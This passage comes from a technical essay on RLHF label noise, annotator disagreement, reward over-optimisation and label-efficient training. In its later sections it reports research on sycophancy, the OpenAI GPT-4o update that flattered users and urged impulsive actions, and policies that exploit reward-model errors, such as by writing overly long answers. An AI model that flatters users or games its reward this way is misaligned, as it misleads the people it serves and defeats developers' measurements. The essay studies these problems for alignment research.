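Dividing the reward using attention or Shapley values adds no human judgement, so if the reward model can't detect the wrong dose of aspirin, no division of its score will correctly attribute the penalty to that error. Labels for individual steps add human information, and SRPO adds information the model derives from a failed attempt.

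Redistribution can, however, reduce the number of samples needed to find the fault, which saves compute but doesn't reduce the need for human labels. The saving is often modest for a 200-token reply, because the policy can generate many more replies and the reward model can score them with little compute. In the engineering task that Ord imagines, each sample would be a million tokens long, so each score would require 5,000 times as much text.

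## How much of human feedback is noise?

The score for an answer depends on people's judgements of which answers are better, however finely a developer divides that score among the answer's tokens. Two careful people often disagree about which answer is better, and whether their disagreement counts as noise depends on what the judgements are supposed to measure.

### Early agreement rates

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, about as often as the contractors for InstructGPT (2022) did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a much lower rate between crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic. Bai's team had selected the crowdworkers for their skill in conversing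 with the model and had not filtered them by agreement.

| Study | Who compared the answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeller and a researcher, on one subset | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, on the same subset | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened contractors | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two contractors who took no screening test | 77% |
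| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | 63% |

The researchers who wrote the instructions for the summaries agreed with each other no more than their labellers did. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a human summary with one from a model that had only imitated people, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF policy. This is a problem for RLHF, because a developer who wants to improve a policy further has to collect comparisons of the second kind. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them had presumably missed something the first time, though some may have given way.

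### From agreement to error

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each judge gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A label that is wrong with probability $e$ provides $1-H(e)$ bits about the right answer, where $H$ is the average information in a pass-or-fail result.

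| Agreement | Error rate of each judge | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.83 |
| 77% | 13% | 0.44 |
| 72% | 17% | 0.35 |
| 63% | 25% | 0.20 |

At 72% agreement, a developer needs nearly three times as many labels as with perfect judges. Labeling more comparisons is more efficient than asking several people about the same one. On these assumptions, one label on each of three comparisons provides 1.04 bits in total, while three labels on one comparison provide 0.69 bits. This supports the usual practice of collecting a single label per comparison.

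One result from Stiennon and colleagues partly tests the assumptions. Where they had enough labels, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone errs independently 17% of the time, the formula predicts a rise to 78%. If people instead agreed perfectly on 44% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, two judges would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote wouldn't raise agreement with the researchers.

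The check can't show that the 17% are mistakes. All these numbers would be the same if, in every pair, 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary and 17% the other. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't assume that either summary is correct, so it fits the data equally well with a gap of 1.6 points between the two summaries and no errors.

### How random flips shrink the reward

Now suppose that judges would choose an answer with probability $P$, but a share $e$ of the labels record the opposite of what the judge would have chosen on reflection. The recorded share is

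$$P'=e+(1-2e)P$$

and a reward model that fits the labels learns a gap of $\log\frac{P'}{1-P'}$ between the two answers.

| True gap in reward | Learned gap with 17% flipped | Learned gap with 39% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.59 | 0.45 |

With unlimited data, randomly flipped labels would still leave the better answer with the higher score, but they would shrink the differences between scores, large differences more than small ones. If the judges know little about medicine and mostly guess, the reward will be almost the same for every answer to a medical question, and training on those questions will be slow for the reason Razin and colleagues give. With limited data, a reward model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

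### Noise estimates by dataset

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with a program called Cleanlab. Cleanlab flags a sample when a classifier that wasn't trained on it confidently predicts a different label from the one in the dataset.

| Dataset | Form of the original judgement | Flagged as noisy |
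|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, from 0 to 3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, from 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score from GPT-4, from 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparison of two replies | 39.0% |
| SHP | Comparison based on Reddit votes | 47.8% |

The three low figures come from datasets that rate single answers and the two high ones from comparisons, so the figure for SHP may not literally mean that nearly half of it is wrong. Pan and colleagues treat every sample as one prompt with one answer. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, which has 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have labelled each reply separately as a winner or a loser.

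That could make correct labels look like noise. Suppose one judge correctly prefers an excellent reply to a good one, and another correctly prefers a poor reply to a terrible one. A classifier that scores the four replies separately would predict that the good one won and the poor one lost. Cleanlab could then flag both labels as errors, which would give a noise estimate of 50%.

Anthropic's workers agreed with the researchers 63% of the time, which gives a rough check on the 39% error rate. If the researchers never erred, the workers erred 37% of the time. If both groups erred equally often, the workers erred 25% of the time. The 39% rate is higher than both.

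The low figures are no more reliable as measures of accuracy. If everyone who labels a dataset overrates long answers, the classifier learns to expect high ratings for long answers and flags none of them. Cleanlab measures how predictable the labels are, and people who consistently apply a bad rule still produce predictable labels.

### When one person gives two answers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for noise by comparing ratings that one person gave to the same or nearly the same thing on a 100-point scale. The ratings come from two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful requests were. The paper counts two ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

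The paper uses a threshold of 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size, so the overall rates are of little use in judging how serious the problem is. The paper also reports a median rate of 56% per person in PRISM, which fits the overall 20% only if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

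The large inconsistencies are more informative. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the same request in different words at 0. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

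Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the prompt, reply and model were identical. They attribute 25 to non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. They call another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These numbers describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the researchers had to infer the causes from the content.

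The findings may not apply to comparisons, which most reward models learn from. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to an insult on both days. Ziegler and colleagues stopped using ratings from 1 to 10 partly because labellers' scores drifted as the model changed and two good labellers often used the scale differently.

Inconsistent people also judged differently on average. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't random error around a common average, but they leave open whether removing these people would produce a better reward model. The correlation could also arise because a person who rates almost everything close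 to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographics, ideology and other personal traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring.

The three kinds of measurement don't share a scale.

| Measurement | What it counts as noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | Any difference between two people | Mistakes they both make |
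| Cleanlab | Labels that a classifier finds surprising | Mistakes that follow a pattern |
| Repeated ratings | Changes in one person's score | Mistakes that the person makes every time |

A dataset could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, two people with firm and opposite political views would rarely agree with each other, but each would almost always give the same answer if asked again.

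### Error or real difference

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers must first decide why they are asking people for judgments. On the extension model, judges stand in for the developers and apply the developers' standards to cases they have no time to check themselves. Disagreement is then error, and the developers can overrule any judge. On the evidence model, judges provide evidence about something other than the developers' standards. Disagreement again suggests that someone is wrong if the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is true, but the spread of opinion is part of the result if the aim is to learn what the community thinks. On the authority model, a representative group of people has some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not their decision matches an outside standard.

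Agreement rates are a sensible quality check for questions of company policy or fact, but they make little sense for a poll, where nobody expects the respondents to agree. Coyne recommends that developers break the judgement into separate questions and choose a suitable model for each.

Asking separate questions about different qualities of an answer can also reduce disagreement. In an experiment for *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference between answers, but 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. By the formula for independent errors, the single question provides about 0.18 bits, and the two separate questions together provide about 0.55 bits. Some of the apparent noise in the overall preferences probably came from people weighing helpfulness against safety differently.

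Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, supportive to another and practical to a third. Each person may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. The remedy is clearer instructions, since filtering people out or building a personal reward model for each of them wouldn't address the cause.

Pan and colleagues, who treat disagreement as error, train a reward model that may ignore a fixed share of the labels, equal to Cleanlab's estimate of the noise. The model tends to ignore labels that contradict those of similar answers. When they deliberately flipped up to 20% of the labels in three datasets, it recovered the originals better than earlier methods did. But they assumed that the original labels were true, so the test shows that the method removes artificial flips, not that it can tell a mistake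 from a sincere minority opinion, which also contradicts the labels of similar answers.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, based on a study in Malaysia. A Malaysian could reasonably say that the country became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers gave 20 participants prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, which three people judged acceptable or unacceptable, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers had majority support. A procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

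The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants who judged the answers accepted one with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. The paper presents the study as a diagnosis, not as an estimate for Malaysia as a whole.

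Raters can accept two answers without disagreeing, since everyone might like both. A reward model could represent that by giving the answers similar scores. This information is lost when a developer reduces the votes to a single winner, or when reinforcement learning concentrates on whichever answer scores slightly higher.

### One score for a divided population

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asks. Suppose 60% of people want a blunt answer about a diagnosis and 40% want a gentle one. A third answer, frank but kind, is a close second choice for everyone. The table gives invented values for how much each group likes each answer.

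| Group | Blunt | Frank but kind | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of judges | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 40% of judges | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

If every judge always chooses the answer they prefer, the blunt answer beats both the frank but kind one and the gentle one by 60% to 40%, so the reward model ranks it first. After enough optimisation, the policy writes mainly blunt answers, and two people in five usually get the answer they like least.

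Judges who sometimes choose inconsistently produce a better result. If each follows the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group picks the blunt answer over the frank but kind one only 62% of the time, because it hardly cares, and the smaller group picks it only 8% of the time. Overall, the frank but kind answer now wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model can learn how strongly people feel from how inconsistently they choose. A developer who tried to clean the data by replacing each person's choices with that person's usual choice would remove this information and change the winner.

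Majority voting distorts a real division of opinion in a similar way. If 60% of people prefer one answer, that answer wins the majority 65% of the time with three random judges and 85% of the time with 25. This helps if the other 40% are mistaken, but if they just have different tastes, the reward model learns that the population is nearly unanimous. Training on the share of votes avoids the exaggeration, though it still produces one score for everybody. Chua and colleagues add that recruiting a more diverse group doesn't help if the developer then averages the differences away.

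### Weighting judges by reliability

A developer with several labels per comparison can estimate which judges to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method from 1979 that assumes each comparison has one true result: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The method starts with a guess at the true results and estimates how often each judge reports each type of result correctly. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

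One reliable judge can outweigh two unreliable ones. Leaving ties aside, suppose one judge who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two others, each right 60% of the time, choose B. The first judge's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two choices together give odds of $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ to 1 for B. The combined odds that A is better are therefore $9/2.25=4$ to 1.

Huang and colleagues also reduce the influence of disputed pairs on training. If $p$ is the share of the reliability-weighted vote for one answer, the pair gets the weight

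$$w=\tfrac12\Big[\tanh\Big(\frac{1-H(p)}{\lambda}\Big)+1\Big]$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\lambda=1$ and equally reliable judges, a unanimous pair gets 0.88 and a vote of three to two gets 0.51. Disputed pairs therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

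The researchers added this to DPO and two related methods, using two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets. It raised scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, in 10 of 12 comparisons, but only four of the gains were statistically significant. When the Llama model was trained with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 judges, the addition raised its score from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain came in a case where ordinary training had lowered the Llama model's score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the addition, the score after training was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

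Much of the benefit may come from leaving out unclear pairs. The method classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and Huang and colleagues don't train on ties. Just removing the pairs the judges were least confident about produced about half the full gain, raising the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%. In older work, though, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model didn't improve when they removed low-confidence labels, or workers who often disagreed with the researchers.

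Reliability weighting assumes that each comparison has one true answer. In a population divided 60 to 40, the method would tend to treat the majority's preferences as the truth and rate the minority as unreliable. If someone in the minority disagreed with the estimated truth often enough, the method would count that person's vote for B as evidence for A. The automatic benchmarks can't show whether this happened, because they don't measure how well a model serves different groups.

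### Asking how much better

Judges can also say how much better an answer is. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, while a choice among seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", carries at most 2.8 bits. Developers have used these labels to give strong preferences more weight or to require a larger gap in reward for them, but they had to choose the weights and gaps by hand.

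Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn where one level ends and the next begins. If $s$ is the difference in reward between two answers and $\zeta_k$ is the upper boundary of level $k$, then

$$P(\text{level}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-s)$$

On a five-level scale with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, if the first answer leads by one point, the model predicts that 27% of judges will call it much better, 35% slightly better, 20% about equal, 14% slightly worse and 5% much worse. A "slightly better" rating therefore counts as different evidence from a "much better" one, unlike in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

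They trained reward models from three base models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The main version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so the improvement is real but not uniform. In one comparison with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, it reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs from 433 to 282. The average margin of the wrong rankings also fell by 87%, but this is harder to interpret because each reward model has its own units and the new method includes a penalty that limits the scale of the scores.

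Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the labels deliberately. Replacing a quarter of them with random ones did no measurable harm, and the model still learned something useful with half of them replaced. Shifting every label by one level had almost no effect, because the learned boundaries could move to compensate. So training on graded labels can still work when judges habitually say "much better" when they mean "better", but moving the boundaries could not correct a shared preference for the wrong answer.

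### Errors that judges share

Collecting more labels for each comparison quickly reduces random error, but it makes errors that most judges share more likely to prevail. If each judge errs independently 17% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 7.7% of the time and a majority vote of five about 3.7%. Suppose instead that 70% of judges prefer a long, confident answer containing a mistake to a short, correct one. A majority vote of three then picks the wrong answer 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 does so 98% of the time.

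In the first experiments on language models, Ziegler and colleagues used four-way choices, so random answers would agree 25% of the time.

| Who chose | Positive-style continuations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeller and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If everyone made independent random errors and the researchers made fewer, a labeller should agree with a researcher more often than with another labeller. The continuations fit this pattern: the predicted agreement between labellers and researchers was 47% and the measured agreement was 44%, within the margin of error. For summaries, the prediction was about 53%, but the measured agreement was 38%. The labellers must have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, which is consistent with the labellers preferring copied sentences. Ten times as many labels from the same people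 would only have trained the reward model to match that standard more accurately.

Shared bias can also come from what people enjoy reading. If most judges prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model learns to favour flattery, and agreement rates and consistency tests will not reveal the bias.

Replacing people with an AI judge reduces random error but can make shared bias worse. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot replies. The average worker's agreement with the mean of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between OpenAI's model o3 and the workers' mean was 0.58. One person's ratings include random mistakes, so a more consistent judge can match the average better without understanding the replies any better. The researchers also read some of the cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to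 side with o3. But when a single model labels a whole dataset, it makes the same mistakes throughout, and there are no other judges' ratings to reveal them.

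## How hard can a reward learned from few labels be optimised?

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce the answers that score highest, and some answers score highly only because of errors in the reward model. At first, people like the answers better as the score rises. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. How soon that happens depends on how many labels the reward model was trained on and how far the policy has moved from the labelled answers.

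### Errors on unfamiliar answers

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be risky to maximise. Suppose it overrates a type of answer that the reference model produces once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 10,000 ordinary answers will probably contain no example, so the error won't affect the measured accuracy. But with InstructGPT's KL penalty, overrating these answers by 0.23 points multiplies their odds at the optimum by about 100,000. If all other answers score alike, this type makes up about half the output.

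Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish random error from failures of extrapolation. For random error, let the learned score be $\hat r=r+\eta$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\eta$ is an independent error. If both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the expected true reward of an answer with score $\hat r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\hat r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

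If the error varies as much as the true reward, an answer that scores two points above average has an expected true reward only one point above average. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the score, but the error can't make it fall, because answers with higher scores are still better on average.

A reversal requires errors that grow as answers become less like the labelled ones. For example, the longer of two labelled answers may nearly always be better, so the reward model learns that length is good. If the data contain no answers of 2,000 words, the reward model can't learn from the labels where the benefit stops. The policy can then earn more reward by writing ever longer answers. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

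### The gold judge

To measure over-optimisation directly, researchers would have to ask many people to judge answers from every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

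They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. For both methods, the distance from the reference model is $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

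As $d$ grew, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell. These curves fitted the results:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R(d)=d\,(g-h\,d)\qquad\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: } R(d)=d\,(g-h\log d)$$

$R(d)$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference model, $g$ sets the early gain, and $h$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $g$ and $h$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be accurate very close to the reference model, because it would be infinitely steep there.

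Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which to stop:

$$d^*=\frac{g}{2h}\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad\qquad d^*=e^{g/h-1}\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

With invented values of $g=1$ and $h=0.4$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 4.5, and falls to zero at a distance of 12.2. If $h$ is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1, at a distance of 10.3, so a moderately better reward model can be optimised much further before the gain starts to fall.

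Larger reward models had this effect. In reinforcement learning, $g$ was nearly the same for all sizes, while $h$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The number of labels also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no benefit.

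At any given distance from the reference model, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the reference model, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also compared policies of two sizes and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

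Using the gold judge in place of people was convenient, but it could make the results look better than they are. It always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better, so the labels contained no noise. It was also a GPT-3 model, like the reward models that learned from it, and related models may share mistakes. Most importantly, the experiment can't detect any difference between the gold judge's scores and what people want.

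### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably not the only weakness that training exploits.

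Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and labels can't identify a good answer that nobody compared. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $2M$ answers is on average at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. That ceiling is 4.6 for 20,000 comparisons and 5.1 for 200,000. Ten times as many labels therefore raise it by only about a tenth. The formula also implies that the safe KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

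Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ did not fit. They selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

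### When people prefer agreement

A reward model can predict human judges' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-known example in deployed systems.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%.

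To find out whether human labels encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features. They used the features to predict which reply people had chosen, and were right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

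*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences in validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, a reward model's slight preference for agreement could dominate the optimal policy's answers. In practice, optimisation had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, which reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

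They also tested how the reward model scored replies to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than both, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeable replies were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

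Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often the models sided with the user's stated opinion.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

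Across this test and two others, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source in these models. But their developers used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs, and longer optimisation against a reward model might have a larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning can also transfer behaviour from other models that have had preference training, as may have happened with Olmo 3's loss of variety.

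### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings sometimes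 favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

That makes the ratings a plausible contributor, but the account doesn't show that they were the cause or how much they contributed. To show this, OpenAI would have needed to train a version with all the other changes but without the ratings, and it reports no such test.

The account is more informative about why OpenAI missed the problem. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users enjoy being agreed with, sycophancy improves both the reward and the trial results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the positive results.

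### More prompts and more labels

More labels should help where the judges are right but the reward model has learned too little from their judgements. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models, with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, to see what improves RLHF. In one experiment, which used over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, the reward rose throughout, but performance in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off.

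The 200,000 items in this work were prompts, which needed no new human judgements, and the reward model stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows the limits of optimising a fixed reward for longer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) instead cites it as evidence that RLHF gains little from much more preference data. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding newly collected prompts made the results worse, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

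Hou and colleagues found that a reward model became better at picking a correct solution from a set of samples when it was trained on more mathematics questions, up to 11,000, or more solutions to each, up to 40. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the results may differ for human preference labels.

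A better reward model also improved the policy only modestly. With four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3% with a reward model of 9 billion parameters, and to 53.5% with one of 32 billion. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels. Larger policies also gained less, with the average improvement in reasoning falling from 4.4% at 9 billion parameters to 1.9% at 200 billion.

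### Choosing which answers to compare

In the simplest form of RLHF, which Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind call offline, people label only the original model's answers, so the policy's answers become less like the labelled ones as training continues. The team made four changes to use labels more efficiently.

**Online updates.** The algorithm collects one comparison for each of 64 prompts, adjusts the reward model and the policy slightly, and then asks for comparisons of answers from the updated policy. The labels therefore cover new kinds of answers as the policy starts to produce them. Gao and colleagues had estimated from their curve that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each, would raise the gold reward by $h\,d\log k$. With the invented values above ($g=1$ and $h=0.4$), four rounds would add 2.5 points to the peak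 of 1.8. This assumes that every round follows the same curve, which can't be true for very short rounds.

**The affirmative nudge.** When the policy has written answers $y$ and $y'$, the update gives $y$ the weight

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, the nudge. If $P$ is 70%, the two answers get weights of 0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the weights are 0.25 and −0.15. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results.

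It is surprising that this works, because adding a constant to every weight wouldn't change the average policy gradient if the answers were ordinary samples from the policy. But the policy sampled each token from only its five most likely options, and the algorithm picked some pairs for their high and low scores. The constant may help by keeping probability on tokens that are already likely under the policy.

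**Reward uncertainty.** The reward model has 100 small additional networks that each give their own version of the score. They start from different random parameters and learn from the same labels. Their predictions should converge where the labels provide clear evidence, but can still differ widely on unfamiliar answers.

**Choice of answer pairs.** For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm requests a label for the pair on which 100 networks' predictions of the judge's choice vary most. If all the networks predict a 50% chance for each answer, the variance is zero, and the algorithm treats the pair as a known toss-up. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the label will be informative. For one prompt, to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.",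 and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 labels gave results as good as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Online updates without the uncertainty estimates also clearly beat the offline method, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. The result is compatible with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their formula assumes that the developer picks all the pairs knowing nothing about the rewards. Slow growth also makes savings in labels look large, because if ten times as many labels improve the offline method only slightly, a slightly better algorithm can match it with a tenth of the labels.

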